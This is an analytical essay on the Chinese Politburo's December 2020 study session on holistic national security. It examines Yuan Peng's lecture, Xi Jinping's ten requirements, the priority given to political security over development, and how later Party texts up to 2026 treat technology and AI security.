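# The Chinese Politburo's December 2020 study session on holistic national security

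## The meeting of 11 December 2020 and its background

On the afternoon of Friday 11 December 2020, the Politburo, the leading body of the Chinese Communist Party, met to study national security. It had 25 members at the time and was led by General Secretary Xi Jinping. Yuan Peng, a specialist on the United States, gave a lecture, the members discussed it, and Xi gave a speech setting out ten requirements for what he calls a "holistic" approach to national security. This was the 26th "collective study session" of the Politburo that took office in 2017.

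The meeting is remembered mainly for the ten requirements, which Party texts still cite as a standard statement of Xi's security doctrine. It is also remembered for how far Xi extended the subject. He put security on a level with economic development and asked officials to attend to it in all Party and state work. "It seems everything is national security now," Bill Bishop wrote in his newsletter Sinocism. Some later readers have also seen the session as a prelude to the National Security Strategy (2021–2025), an unpublished document that the Politburo reviewed on 18 November 2021, according to the translation in Neican's *Politburo meeting* (2021).

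Journalists at the time focused mostly on how rare the session was. The South China Morning Post's *Why did China's Communist Party elite need a lecture on the US?* called it the Politburo's first study session on national security since April 2014. That is true only if sessions on specific areas of security are excluded. Lance Gore, a political scientist in Singapore, lists every session up to October 2020 in an appendix to *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020), including one on public security in May 2015 and one on financial security in April 2017. Both would qualify under Xi's broad definition of security.

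Some reports also give the wrong date for the meeting. State television disclosed the session on 12 December, as CCAS's *China-Leadership* (2020) explains, which is probably why Bloomberg News (2020) dated the meeting to that day. The "Nov. 12" in the newsletter Pekingnology (2020) is a slip.

### Study sessions and readouts

Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao began the study sessions on 26 December 2002, and by October 2020 the Politburo had held 144, usually a month or two apart. In Gore's account, the members sit by rank around an oval table in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, with the lecturer at one end and the general secretary at the other. The lecture takes about 80 minutes, questions and discussion 30, and the general secretary's closing remarks 10. The Party's Central Policy Research Office manages the lectures' topics and content, and Gore presumes that it also vets the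 lecturers. Qin Yaqing, a scholar who spoke on world politics in 2004, recalled preparing for four months, with several mock seminars, for a 45-minute lecture.

Under Xi, the chairman took a larger part in the sessions and lecturers a smaller one. He cut the number of lecturers from two to one, invited more officials and fewer scholars, and sometimes did without a lecturer. His speech at his first session, in November 2012, was almost 7,000 Chinese characters long, which Gore estimates would take him 45 to 50 minutes to read aloud. Gore concludes that the sessions were turning into a venue for "policy signalling or political charade", where Xi delivers the authoritative statement on a subject and official media then spread it. Gore wrote this three weeks before the December session, which fits his description fairly well, as far as outsiders can tell.

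After each session the state news agency Xinhua issues a readout, an official summary of the topic, the lecturer and selected parts of the general secretary's remarks. It leaves out what was said in the discussion. The December readout says in two sentences that Yuan, the lecturer, explained the subject and "put forward work suggestions", and that the members listened carefully and held a discussion. These sentences are a template. They match the readout of the previous session, on intellectual property, word for word except for the lecturer's name and post. Both readouts are reprinted, one after the other, in Southeast University's *学习资料汇编* (2020), a booklet of study materials for the university's Party committees. Several foreign reports quoted the "work suggestions" as news, but the wording does not show what Yuan advised or whether any member disagreed with him.

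### The doctrine of 2014

Xi had introduced holistic national security (总体国家安全观) on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission. Translators also render the term as "comprehensive", "overall" or "total" national security. The commission, which Xi chairs, is a Party body that coordinates security policy across the Party and the government. The Central Committee, the larger Party body to which Politburo members belong, had decided in November 2013 to create it. Xi argued then that China was under pressure both abroad and at home, and that the existing security machinery was inadequate and needed a strong platform to coordinate it. Lanzhou University's *学习参考* (2025), a collection of official quotations, includes the passage.

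The definition comes from Xi's 2014 speech, published in English as *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021). In it, Xi ranks several kinds of security. He calls the people's security the "ultimate goal", political security the "fundamental task" and economic security the "foundation". Military, cultural and public security are means of guaranteeing the rest, and China should also promote international security. Political security means the security of the Party's rule and of the political system. Xi told the Commission that the Party should make national security its top priority to secure its own leading role.

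He then named eleven fields that a national security system should bring together: military, homeland, political, economic, cultural, social, resource, ecological, nuclear, information, and science and technology security. The list mixes traditional security, which concerns armies and territory, with non-traditional security, which covers threats such as epidemics, financial crises and cyberattacks. Xi asked officials to attend to both kinds. He also asked them to attend to both development and security, reasoning that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. That second pairing is the part of the doctrine that moved up in rank in 2020.

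Ten days after the speech, the Politburo held the study session that the South China Morning Post counted as the last before Yuan's. The lecturer was Wang Yongqing, a senior official of the Party commission in charge of police and courts. The newspaper reported that he spoke about counterterrorism, while Gore gives his subject as state security and social stability.

### Late 2020

On 29 October 2020 the Central Committee adopted its proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan, which was to cover 2021–2025, and it released them on 3 November. The proposals, called the 2020 Recommendations here, set priorities for economic and social policy but contain no numerical targets. The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, note that the document is unusual in also setting basic economic objectives for 2035.

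Xi opened his December speech with this document. For the first time, he said, the guiding principles for a five-year plan period included "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), meaning that economic growth and security are to be planned together. The Recommendations also gave the matter its own chapter, which calls for upholding the holistic approach, implementing the national security strategy and forestalling risks of all kinds, according to Xinhua's *CPC unveils proposals for formulating 14th five-year plan, long-range goals* (2020). Jie, a Peking University scholar of international relations, notes in the essay *理论视野下的安全与发展* that the formula had been in use for some years and that the change was its promotion to a guiding principle.

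The Central Committee had already settled the main point before the Politburo met with Yuan. A Chinese commentary in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security* traces the requirement on development and security directly to the October decision. The Politburo's other business on 11 December also suggests this. At a regular meeting that day on economic work for 2021, it called for supply chains under firmer Chinese control and for stronger antitrust enforcement.

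The reason the promotion came in 2020 is harder to document. Xi attributed it to China's stage of development and to "the situation and tasks" it faced in security, without naming a particular threat. Neither the pandemic nor the United States appears in the published text, but both were on the minds of people close to the leadership. A senior official at the Central Party School, which trains the Party's leading cadres, described the coming plan period as one of accelerating global change and lasting effects from the pandemic. The Washington think tank CSIS translated the official's article as *China's Development Environment is Facing Profound and Complex Changes*.

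In May 2020 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Ministry of State Security, China's top intelligence body, had given Xi and other leaders an internal paper on the aftermath of the pandemic. According to the story as quoted by Sinocism, the paper said global hostility to China was at its highest since the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 and warned that the country should prepare for a worst case of armed confrontation with the United States. Zichen Wang, who brought the story up again in Pekingnology in December, could not verify it. The story is relevant here because the paper reportedly came from Yuan Peng's institute.

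### Yuan Peng and his essay

Yuan, born in 1967, was president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) and had spent his whole career there, apart from stays as a visiting scholar at the Atlantic Council and the Brookings Institution in Washington. In the introduction to his translation of Yuan's *Political Gamesmanship and American Chaos*, David Ownby calls Yuan an important voice explaining the United States to the Chinese elite. The South China Morning Post describes CICIR as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, and John Dotson's *Year-End CCP Politburo Meetings Stress Political Loyalty*, in China Brief, calls it a branch of the ministry. From outside, it looks like a think tank, with a journal and conferences.

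Observers who spoke to the South China Morning Post took the choice of Yuan, an America specialist, as a sign that the leadership feared rivalry with Washington could destabilise the regime. Analysts in Apple Daily's *US-China expert leads Communist Party's learning session* (2020) took it as a sign that the leadership was confused about the United States. Either may be right, but both interpretations rest only on Yuan's field of study. He was also head of an institute that works for the security ministry, which would explain the invitation just as well.

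Xinhua released nothing of the lecture, so the nearest substitute is an essay Yuan had published about half a year earlier, *新冠疫情与百年变局* ("The COVID-19 Pandemic and Major Changes Unseen in Centuries", 2020). Yuan observes that great wars have usually been what changes the international order, and he judges the shock of the pandemic to be no smaller than that of a world war. In his view, the old order can hardly continue and no new one is ready. He compares the moment to the years after the First World War, with the United States now in Britain's position, too weak to lead but still strong enough to stop anyone else from taking over. He therefore expects American policy towards China to harden whoever wins the 2020 election.

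Yuan did not expect a second Cold War. He thought the Chinese and American economies were too entangled, America's allies too divided, China's ties with Russia too firm, and Japan and India too keen to profit from both sides. He saw two economic circles as more likely, one around each power, without a complete break between them. He expected competition over advanced technology to take the place of the Cold War's arms race.

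The passage that bears on the December session comes at the very end, where Yuan lists what China must do before it starts its next stage of growth. The last item is to get the relation between development and security right. The pandemic had exposed weaknesses in biosecurity. Yuan warns that without security, China could be attacked from outside "halfway across the river", and at home it could lose the gains of development overnight. Deng Xiaoping's best-known slogan, from 1992, was that development is the hard truth, meaning the imperative that overrides others. Yuan amends this to say that after forty years of reform, "secure development" is the real hard truth.

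Pekingnology compared these lines with Xi's remarks and suggested that the overlap might not be a coincidence. Wang saw two matches. Yuan and Xi, in his second requirement, both call economic security the basis of national security. Yuan also wants development and security in balance, and Xi's fourth requirement gives them equal weight.

This is weak evidence of influence, because both ideas are in Xi's speech of April 2014, the first in almost the same words. Yuan was writing within the doctrine and refers to it by name in the passage at issue. In a later essay, also available from CSIS, he credits Xi with having "creatively proposed" it, though any official in his position would write that. His one distinctive phrase, the amendment to Deng, does not appear in the published version of Xi's remarks. If the Party's policy office managed the content of the lecture, as Gore describes, one would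 expect the lecturer and Xi to agree in any case.

Yuan may still have helped persuade Xi, before the lecture, that the pandemic made an old formula urgent. His essay came out months before the Recommendations, and his institute had other ways of reaching the leadership, including the internal paper if Reuters's report was accurate. If he did influence Xi, the lecture would have reflected his existing standing rather than changed anyone's mind.

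### The two published texts

Every account of what Xi said on 11 December is based on two official texts. The first is the Chinese readout of December 2020, which gives the ten requirements as reported speech in full sentences. Xinhua's English version shortens each requirement to one line, and the summary in China Daily's *National security matters to prosperity, Xi stresses* (2020) is hardly longer. The second text, *Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security* (2023), is a first-person version of the speech in the fourth volume of Xi's collected speeches, *The Governance of China*. A footnote describes it as the "main points" of what he said.

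The book and the readout agree closely in substance, so the book is not an independent check on the readout. Neither is a transcript. The readout covers the ten requirements in fewer than a thousand characters, while a study-session speech Xi gave in 2015 runs to 4,300. The Party journal *Qiushi* published that speech nearly five years after he gave it. If the December 2020 speech was of similar length, most of it is still unpublished.

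In the Chinese version of the second requirement, Xi ranks three kinds of security, as he had in 2014, calling the people's security the purpose, political security the root and economic security the foundation. The book's English version drops this ranking and calls all three "of great importance". The Chinese readout is therefore the better guide to the wording, and the book is useful mainly as the official English translation.

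## The ten requirements Xi set out

In Chinese, each of the ten requirements opens with the same verb, *jianchi* (坚持), to uphold or adhere to something, and Party writers call them the "ten upholds". In the list below, details from the Chinese readout, which Sinocism reprinted in full, fill out the official English in Xi's collected speeches:

1. Uphold the Party's "absolute leadership" over national security, with the Central Committee in command. Party committees at every level must carry out the "responsibility system", a set of internal Party rules that makes security part of their job.
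2. Follow a Chinese path that treats political security, the people's security and the supremacy of national interests as one whole. The people's security is the purpose of the work, political security its root and economic security its base.
3. Do everything in national security for the people and in reliance on them. Officials should draw on the public's initiative and protect its "security rights and interests".
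4. Give development and security equal weight, so that each strengthens the other. Officials should consider security more when they pursue development, and aim for a "dynamic balance".
5. Put political security first, which means protecting state power and the political system.
6. Promote security in every field, and handle traditional and non-traditional threats together. Officials should use the "coordination mechanism" for security work and the "toolbox" of security policies.
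7. Give prominence to preventing risks. Officials should get better at predicting dangers, and should find and remove them "in the bud".
8. Promote common security among countries, through cooperation and better global security governance.
9. Modernise the security system through reform and the rule of law. A clause here covers the use of science and technology, and another the ability to "shape" the security situation.
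10. Build up the corps of national security officials and the Party's organisation among them, with political commitment in the lead.

The published text attached no deadline, budget or measure of success to the ten requirements. Much of the list was also several years old. The Center for Strategic Translation's *What Is the Deeper Significance of the Phrase Leverage the New Security* lists five "integrations", or pairs of things to plan together, that Xi had attached to the doctrine in 2014. Three of them return in the fourth, sixth and eighth requirements. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), Chen Yixin, then Minister of State Security, dates the "one whole" of the second requirement to a speech of April 2018. Zichen Wang of Pekingnology, however, singled out the "toolbox" as a phrase he had not met before. Xi was mostly putting existing pieces into one list,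 but that list lasted, and in 2024 Chen called it the doctrine's "core essence".

The official English version of the ninth requirement translates "shape" as an ability "to create positive momentum", so English readers can easily miss the term. Chen Wenqing, then Minister of State Security, explained the idea in a People's Daily essay on 31 December 2020, three weeks after the session, which the Center for Strategic Translation published in English as *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought*. He wrote that shaping is a higher and more forward-looking form of safeguarding. The Center's translators compare it to what American analysts call shaping the security environment, or arranging conditions so that crises either do not arise or are easier to resolve in one's own favour.

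Together, several of the requirements make every Party committee responsible for security in every field and call on officials to act before a danger is obvious. Jude Blanchette, a China specialist at CSIS, describes where this can lead in *The Edge of an Abyss* (China Leadership Monitor, 2022). The Party committee of Niangziguan, a town of 11,446 people about 224 miles from Beijing, drew up a plan to guard against "color revolutions" (the Party's term for uprisings it blames on foreign powers), terrorist hideouts and infiltration by foreign Catholics. Blanchette thinks it highly unlikely that any of these would reach the town. Wang Yizhou, a professor at Peking University, warned at a conference in April 2022 that a growing list of security concerns could overwhelm ministries and misguide national decisions.

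An official with limited time therefore needs to know what comes first. Xi addressed this by ranking the people's security, political security and economic security, and by giving equal weight to development and security.

### The people's security and the Party's

The second requirement makes the people's security the purpose of the work, and the fifth puts political security first. Despite appearing to conflict, the two are compatible if "purpose" means what the work is for and "first" means what officials must look after before anything else. A ship's crew can put keeping the ship afloat ahead of every other task without believing that the ship matters more than the passengers.

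The argument that protecting the Party also protects the people holds only if the people have no alternative to the Party and the Party has no interests of its own. The Party asserts both. In April 2022, the office of the Central National Security Commission and the Party's propaganda department issued a textbook for officials on the doctrine. Its chapter on political security, available in English as the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security*, uses the fifth requirement, word for word, as its title. The chapter says that without political security the country would "disintegrate like a sheet of loose sand", and that the Party "does not have any special interest of its own". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the chapter's long passage on corruption, which warns of interest groups forming inside the Party and capturing leading officials.

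John Dotson, writing in China Brief in January 2021, called political security "thinly coded language" for keeping the Party in power. He cited the first, second and fifth requirements to show how prominent the theme was in Xi's remarks. He was right about the meaning, and the Party does not dispute it. The textbook defines political security as safeguarding the Party's "ruling position and leadership status", along with the socialist system. The 2020 wording also suggests this meaning. The official English translation of the fifth requirement uses "state power" for *zhengquan* (政权), the word Chinese translators usually choose for "regime" in "regime change".

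Blanchette goes further. He thinks "CCP security" would be a more accurate name, and he concludes that the doctrine places the Party, "functionally speaking", above the well-being and security of the Chinese people. Part of his evidence is an article on a website run by the Party's personnel department, which compares political security to the heart because even the strongest body dies if its heart stops. Like the ship argument, this comparison puts the heart first because the body needs it, so someone who makes it may sincerely care most about the body. Stronger evidence is in the Chinese text of Chen Yixin's article, where he calls political security the "highest" national security (最高的国家安全). The English translation omits "highest".

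Deciding between the Party's account and Blanchette's requires a case in which public safety and the Party's standing conflict. Suppose county inspectors discover that a chemical plant has contaminated the tap water. Repairs will take a week, and residents have started posting photographs of brown water online. The county government owns the plant, so the news will embarrass the local Party committee.

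The repair is consistent with all the requirements. Clean water serves the people's security, and an early repair is the kind of prevention Xi calls for in the seventh requirement. The difficulty is what to tell the public during the week. The people's security requires an immediate warning, which the photographs help to spread. But under the textbook's chapter on political security, officials should stop "non-political risks from growing into political risks" and keep local problems from becoming system-wide. They should also assume that major incidents on the internet "have never been the work of individuals acting on sudden impulses" but were planned and organised. An official who believes this has a reason to delete the photographs, which would leave some residents still drinking the water.

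A shrewder official might warn everyone at once, on the grounds that a cover-up would hurt the Party more once it was exposed. The textbook also offers some support for this reasoning, since it treats popular discontent as a danger to the Party and argues that sparing a few hundred or thousand corrupt officials would offend 1.4 billion people. The residents would then be safe, but only because of a calculation about the Party's reputation. If the official judged that a warning would hurt the Party more than a cover-up, the fifth requirement would favour silence.

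So Blanchette has the stronger argument about the written doctrine. Treating the people's and the Party's security as one whole effectively assumes that they never conflict, and it gives officials no procedure for when they do. The only rule for choosing between them is in the fifth requirement. Officials' behavior doesn't depend only on the doctrine, since some will warn the public whatever the textbook says, and others hid bad news long before the doctrine existed.

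The ranking has been stable. The report to the Party congress of October 2022, which Xinhua published in English as *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2022), ranks the two in the same words as Xi's 2014 speech. In February 2025, Xi told another Politburo study session to put political security first, according to Xinhua.

### Development and security

Deng's slogan that development is the hard truth meant that officials should choose growth when goals conflicted. His successor Jiang Zemin made it an official tenet in 1997. It was easy to apply because superiors could measure a locality's economic output and compare it with its neighbours'. Few officials could have doubted that the system favoured growth, although researchers still disagree about how far growth figures decided promotions, as a note in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration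 of Development and Security* points out.

Zichen Wang took the fourth requirement to mean that officials could no longer override certain risks in the name of development. The wording slightly favors security. Xi wants officials to consider security more when they pursue development, but he doesn't ask them to consider growth more when they pursue security, although he does want security work to create good conditions for the economy. This makes sense as a correction, because if growth used to come first, giving the two equal weight means raising the priority of security.

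Official writers disagreed on how development and security relate. On 15 December 2020 a language column, China Daily's *每日一词∣总体国家安全观 a holistic approach to national security* (2020), described development as the basis and purpose of security, and security as the condition and guarantee of development. Chen Wenqing's essay two weeks later called security the premise of development and said that development guarantees security. The difference may only reflect loose drafting. But if development is the purpose of security, then security is a means to growth and should give way when it slows growth too much, a limit that Chen's version does not contain.

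His essay is the fullest early commentary by a senior official on the fourth requirement. He compares development and security to the two wheels of a cart or the two wings of a bird. He argues from history that great powers rose or declined depending on whether they managed both, and that Chinese dynasties mostly fell because they failed to do so. He repeats Jiang's formula that development is the Party's top priority, but adds that "one cannot be prioritized at the expense of the other". He wants officials to study which major risks the economy will face and how to build security work into every field of development. He also wants new laws on non-traditional threats, stronger security reviews and a full role for the "specialized institutions", which include his own ministry.

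The Center for Strategic Translation's editors find something "self-serving" in Chen Wenqing's support for this formula. If development and security are inseparable, security officials should take part in economic planning, and he had spent his career among them. The last part of the essay supports the editors' point. His career explains why he would welcome the formula, but not why the Party had already adopted it in October. In 2022 he joined the Politburo and took charge of the Party commission that oversees the police and courts.

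Xi had begun using the formula in 2014, six years before the study session. Howard Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, traced its spread in a 2022 paper on which the Center's editors draw heavily. In Wang's judgement, Xi's 2014 speeches "did not signal a collective decision" by the leadership to rank security equally with development. For several years the new slogans appeared only in security documents, or in the security sections of general ones such as the report to the 2017 Party congress. The 2016 five-year plan kept the old language of development as the "first priority", as did many officials of the State Council, China's cabinet. Xi also returned to growth-centred slogans in several major speeches. The new wording spread faster from 2018, and in 2021 it received its own section in the 14th Five-Year Plan.

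The editors suggest that the slow start may show the limits of Xi's power in his first term. They attribute the later success to Xi having had time to replace officials who owed their careers to other leaders, and to slowing growth and the trade war with the United States, which had made the old approach less convincing. Both explanations are plausible, but a record of slogans shows what officials wrote and not why. An economic planner who left out the new phrase in 2016 may have been resisting Xi, or may have thought it belonged in someone else's document.

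The old slogan also survived. Chen Wenqing used it in 2020, and the 2022 textbook still calls development the Party's top priority. Blanchette nevertheless thinks that security now takes precedence, citing Xi's 2016 statement that national security is the "top priority". RSIS's *Beijing's National Security Strategy after the 20th Communist Party Congress*, a summary of a Singapore seminar, is more cautious. It says that development remains a priority, but that security can override it when the leadership feels threatened. English translations exaggerate the conflict by using "top priority" for two different Chinese phrases. Development is the "first task" (第一要务) and security the "matter of first importance" (头等大事). Even so, an official could not tell from these phrases which should yield. Xi's most recent revision of Deng does not settle this either. Xinhua reported that he told officials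 at the February 2025 session that development is the hard truth and that security is too.

### A planner's choice: imported chips

Zichen Wang suggested within days of the session that losing access to essential computer chips could now count as a national security issue. Chips are a good test of the fourth requirement because they are cheap to import, but relying on those imports is risky.

Suppose Chinese manufacturers buy ten million control chips a year from abroad at 100 yuan each, and a domestic supplier could make equivalent ones for 150. Under Deng's slogan, a planner would easily choose to buy abroad, because doing so saves 500 million yuan a year that the manufacturers can invest in growth.

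Under the fourth requirement the planner must also count the chance that a foreign government will stop the sales. If a stoppage would cost 20 billion yuan in lost production, and buying at home would avoid the whole loss, the domestic chips are worth the extra 500 million yuan a year when the chance of a stoppage is above 2.5 per cent a year. The balance is "dynamic" because the planner has to repeat the calculation as conditions change. Worse relations with the exporting country raise the risk, and the price gap narrows if the domestic supplier improves with practice. The planner could also buy only a fifth of the chips at home, which would cost an extra 100 million yuan a year and keep a second supplier in business, or build a stockpile to keep production going for a while after a stoppage.

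Xi's formula contains none of the numbers that would make the arithmetic easy. Nobody knows the chance of an embargo to within a few percentage points, and here a few points decide the answer. "Equal weight" does not specify how much growth a planner should give up for a given reduction in risk, or how many years ahead to look. It also leaves open who pays. If the manufacturers do, they may lose customers to foreign rivals with cheaper parts, and if the state does, the money comes out of some other programme.

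Xi's ranking of the three kinds of security doesn't settle the choice between cheap parts and a reliable supply either, because both serve economic security. A planner could get around this by calling a chip shortage a threat to political security. The fifth requirement would then justify domestic chips at almost any price, which gives a ministry that wants funding a reason to describe its projects that way.

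The 2022 textbook tends to favour domestic suppliers. Its chapter on the fourth requirement calls "strangleholds", the points where foreigners can cut off technology that Chinese firms need, the "Achilles' Heel" of the economy. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors conclude that growth cannot justify dependency in this view, although they stress that the aim is to trade from a stronger position, not to stop trading. They suspect that some of the chapter's other security arguments, such as those for reducing inequality and pollution, are attempts to justify existing policies after the fact, but they find the case for self-reliance less forced. However, the textbook came out sixteen months after the study session, and Xi mentions neither self-reliance nor imports in the published text of the fourth requirement.

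## What the session said about technology and emerging domains

The published text of the December 2020 session contains one explicit clause on science and technology, in the ninth requirement, where Xi asks for a greater "ability to apply science and technology in safeguarding national security". The text does not mention artificial intelligence, data or emerging domains.

The sixth requirement, on security "in all areas", is where a list of fields would most likely appear. In it, Xi asks officials to handle traditional and non-traditional threats together, but he gives no example of either. (The official English has "conventional and non-conventional challenges", which sounds like a reference to weapons.) The word "innovation" appears in three of the requirements, where Xi applies it to the ideas, institutions and methods of security work and to international cooperation. "Methods" could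 include technical ones, but he does not say so.

The leadership was thinking about these subjects at the time. Eleven days earlier, the Politburo had held a study session on intellectual property, and the booklet from Southeast University reprints Xi's remarks. He asked for better protection of intellectual property in big data, artificial intelligence and gene technology. He also wanted China to develop and protect its own "key core technologies" where national security depends on them, and to control the transfer of sensitive intellectual property abroad. On 11 December, the same day as the national security session, the Politburo called for stronger strategic technologies at a separate meeting on the economy, according to Global Times' *Top CPC meeting stresses industrial chain self-reliance, tech strength in 2021* (2020).

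Other meetings that season covered technology, which may be why it received so little attention in this one. Xi may have said more about it at the session, but no published source shows that he did.

### Three ideas about technology and security

Xi's ninth requirement was about using technology for security. An example would be a customs office using an AI program to look for explosives in X-ray images of luggage.

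If the program runs only on foreign chips and a foreign government could cut off the supply, the office has a technology security (科技安全) problem. That term covers China's scientific and technological capacity, including its access to key technologies. Smugglers might also learn to fool the program, or hackers might steal travellers' data from it. Those dangers come with the new technology itself and fall under emerging-domain security (新型领域安全).

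These aims can conflict. The best foreign program might find more explosives but make the office more dependent on foreign chips. Read literally, the technology clause of the ninth requirement contains no instruction to buy Chinese products.

Technology security has been part of the doctrine from the start, as science and technology was among the eleven fields Xi named in 2014. The concern dates back further. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025) quotes a 2006 State Council plan, which warned that in key areas "real core technologies cannot be bought". Officials then still expected Chinese firms to learn such technologies by joining the world economy. By 2016 the State Council was complaining that other countries controlled certain key core technologies. It listed fields in which China should build up its own research and industry, including high-end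 chips by 2020 and quantum communications and robotics by 2030.

The Center for Strategic Translation thinks this drive had more to do with economic security than with military power. Chinese planners feared that hostile foreigners could use the country's growth as leverage against it, and American export controls then seemed to prove them right. The 2022 textbook for officials has a separate section on technology security.

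Xi's ten requirements don't mention technology security, but this isn't evidence that technology had lost importance. He was setting out general rules for security work, and he singled out only political security, the people's security and economic security. His published remarks also leave out nuclear, cyber and food security.

The use of technology for security was also well established by late 2020. In *Internal Security & Grand Strategy*, her testimony to a US congressional commission, Greitens (2021) argued that China's pandemic response both drew on and strengthened its public security infrastructure. She described a strategy of "prevention and control", in which the authorities try to deal with threats before they develop. Surveillance for this purpose fits both the technology clause and the seventh requirement, on finding dangers early. But Xi gives no examples, so the clause could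 equally cover flood sensors or code-breaking.

Greitens also listed technology's role in building a national security system among the highlights of the Central Committee's October 2020 meeting. The Chinese phrase she quotes in support is about modernising governance and does not mention technology, though her interpretation may still be right.

### The chapter Xi pointed to

Xi cited the security chapter of the 2020 Recommendations at the start of his speech. If that chapter covers emerging domains, he still referred to them, at least indirectly.

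Paragraph 50 of the 2020 Recommendations covers emerging domains in one eight-character phrase, 维护新型领域安全 ("safeguard emerging-domain security"). The phrase ends a sentence about ecological security and the supervision of nuclear safety, in a paragraph on economic security. The Recommendations do not list these domains or specify what officials should do about them.

The same paragraph also sets the goal of making major technologies "secure and controllable", along with important industries, infrastructure and strategic resources. The neighbouring paragraphs mention cybersecurity and biosecurity. The chapter does not mention AI or data security, although the next chapter, on the armed forces, calls for faster development of "intelligent" weapons.

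The session is only weakly linked to emerging domains. Xi cited the chapter to show how important security had become, but he did not repeat its phrase about emerging domains. The Central Committee had put these domains on its agenda six weeks before Yuan's lecture, and nothing in the published text shows that the session gave them higher priority.

In April 2021 Yuan's institute opened a research centre on the holistic doctrine, with Yuan as secretary general. In a text issued that year, the centre predicted that threats would emerge in "new frontiers" such as the polar regions, the deep sea, the internet, AI and space. Its researchers argued that traditional ideas of sovereignty fit these areas badly because they have no clear geographical borders. Yuan may have made the same argument to the Politburo in December 2020, but the text came out after his lecture and is not evidence of what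 he told the members.

### The statement of November 2021

The official list of security fields was growing during this period. In November 2021, a Central Committee resolution on the Party's history named sixteen fields. It kept the eleven from 2014, with cyberspace in place of information, and added overseas interests, outer space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biosecurity. It did not name AI or data, though the list ended with "among others". A later list of twenty fields adds finance, food, data and AI.

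The Politburo did name AI that same month, in the statement it issued after reviewing the National Security Strategy (2021–2025). The Chinese statement has all three of the ideas about technology and security, as a comparison with the two earlier texts shows:

| Text | Technology as a tool | Technology security | Emerging-domain security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Recommendations, security chapter | Absent | Major technologies to be "secure and controllable" | Present, with no list of fields |
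| Study session, December 2020 | Better use of science and technology | Absent | Absent |
| Politburo statement, November 2021 | More attention to technology's enabling power | A priority field, with self-reliance as the aim | A priority field, with no list of fields |

The statement lists political, economic, social, technology and emerging-domain security as examples of priority fields. The Politburo also asks for faster improvement in the ability to govern "biosecurity, cyber security, data security and artificial intelligence security", in Neican's translation.

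Those four may not be a definition of emerging-domain security, though the layout of the statement gives some support for reading them that way. After naming the five fields, the Politburo discusses political threats, the economy, technological self-reliance and social stability, followed by the sentence that mentions AI. If each passage matches one of the five fields, the AI sentence is the one left for emerging domains. But that sentence begins with controlling the coronavirus, which suggests that the drafters may simply have been collecting current problems. They also left out space, the deep sea and the polar regions, all of which the history resolution had just added.

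Shen's *US-China tech war*, a report for the South China Morning Post, described biosecurity and the security of the internet, data and AI as fields that Beijing considers important for the future. That summary is sensible however exactly the category is defined. The report led with "technology security" and the goal of self-sufficiency. This was a fair choice for the 2021 statement, but it does not show that the December 2020 session had the same emphasis.

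Neican translated the 2021 priority 新型领域安全 (emerging-domain security) as "non-traditional security", the same English words it used for 非传统安全, the term in Xi's sixth requirement. The official English version of the session uses "non-conventional" for the term in the requirement, but a reader who knows the requirement from a more literal translation could mistake the 2021 priority for a repeat of it. The Chinese term for the 2021 priority does not appear in the December text.

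The translators knew the difference, since they refer to "traditional, non-traditional and emerging security challenges" in their introduction. Their choice is understandable, because many dangers in emerging domains are non-traditional. But the categories differ, since a missile attack on a satellite would be a traditional military threat in an emerging domain, and a bank run is a non-traditional threat in an old one.

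The statement briefly calls for better governance of AI but doesn't mention any law, agency or type of accident. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both security and safety, so "AI security" can cover both a foreign attack on a model and a model giving a patient the wrong dose. The unpublished strategy may have been more precise.

### AI in the texts of 2025 and 2026

The Politburo devoted a study session to AI on 25 April 2025, at which the engineer Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured. This is the closest comparison with the December 2020 session because it was the same kind of meeting and produced the same kind of readout. According to the translation in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2025), Xi told the members that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. To keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, he asked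 for laws, policies, ethical standards and rules on its use, and for a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

Technology security was just as prominent. Xi acknowledged that China was still weak in basic theory and key core technologies, and he called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. He wanted AI hardware and software under China's own control. In the customs example, he was asking for both a program that smugglers cannot fool and Chinese chips to run it on.

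The government published its white paper on national security on 12 May 2025. The rough English version that Erickson (2025) posted in *New White Paper* calls new technology a "double-edged sword". According to the white paper, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring unpredictable risks and could reshape the global security landscape. It lists the safety and reliability of emerging fields among the tasks of national security, alongside protecting the Party's rule and the country's territory. Its survey of the world treats space, the deep sea, the polar regions and cyberspace as non-traditional challenges, but covers AI in a separate paragraph on technology. Official writers had evidently still not settled on one way to classify these fields.

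The 15th Five-Year Plan outline of March 2026, which covers 2026–2030, has the most detailed requests. On the risks of AI, it calls for:

- better laws and ethical rules;
- registration of algorithms with the authorities, transparency requirements and safety assessments;
- risk management over the whole life of an AI system, from monitoring and early warning to emergency response;
- rules on who owns AI-generated material, and on the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users;
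- action against data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information.

The planners also want to use AI in security work, for early warning, command decisions and rapid response, and for jobs such as public order, disaster relief and workplace safety. Their proposal makes the idea in Xi's ninth requirement more specific by naming a technology and its uses.

All of these provisions are in the part of the outline on digital development. The part on national security does not mention AI. It contains a brief call to strengthen the use of technology and to build security capacity in "emerging fields", which it again does not list. The word for "emerging" here is 新兴 ("newly rising") rather than the 新型 ("new-type") used in 2020 and 2021, but the two terms probably mean much the same.

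The outline has the same four items, in the same order, that Xi listed at the AI session in April 2025: laws and regulations, policies, rules on use, and ethical standards. It then repeats his sequence of monitoring, warning and emergency response almost exactly. The planners were very likely working from that session. The ten requirements of December 2020 contain no similar language.

The phrase "emerging-domain security" can't be traced to the session either. It appears in the Recommendations of October 2020 and the statement of November 2021, but not in the December 2020 text. The Politburo could have taken it directly from the Recommendations, whose wording on the safety of food and medicines it also repeated.

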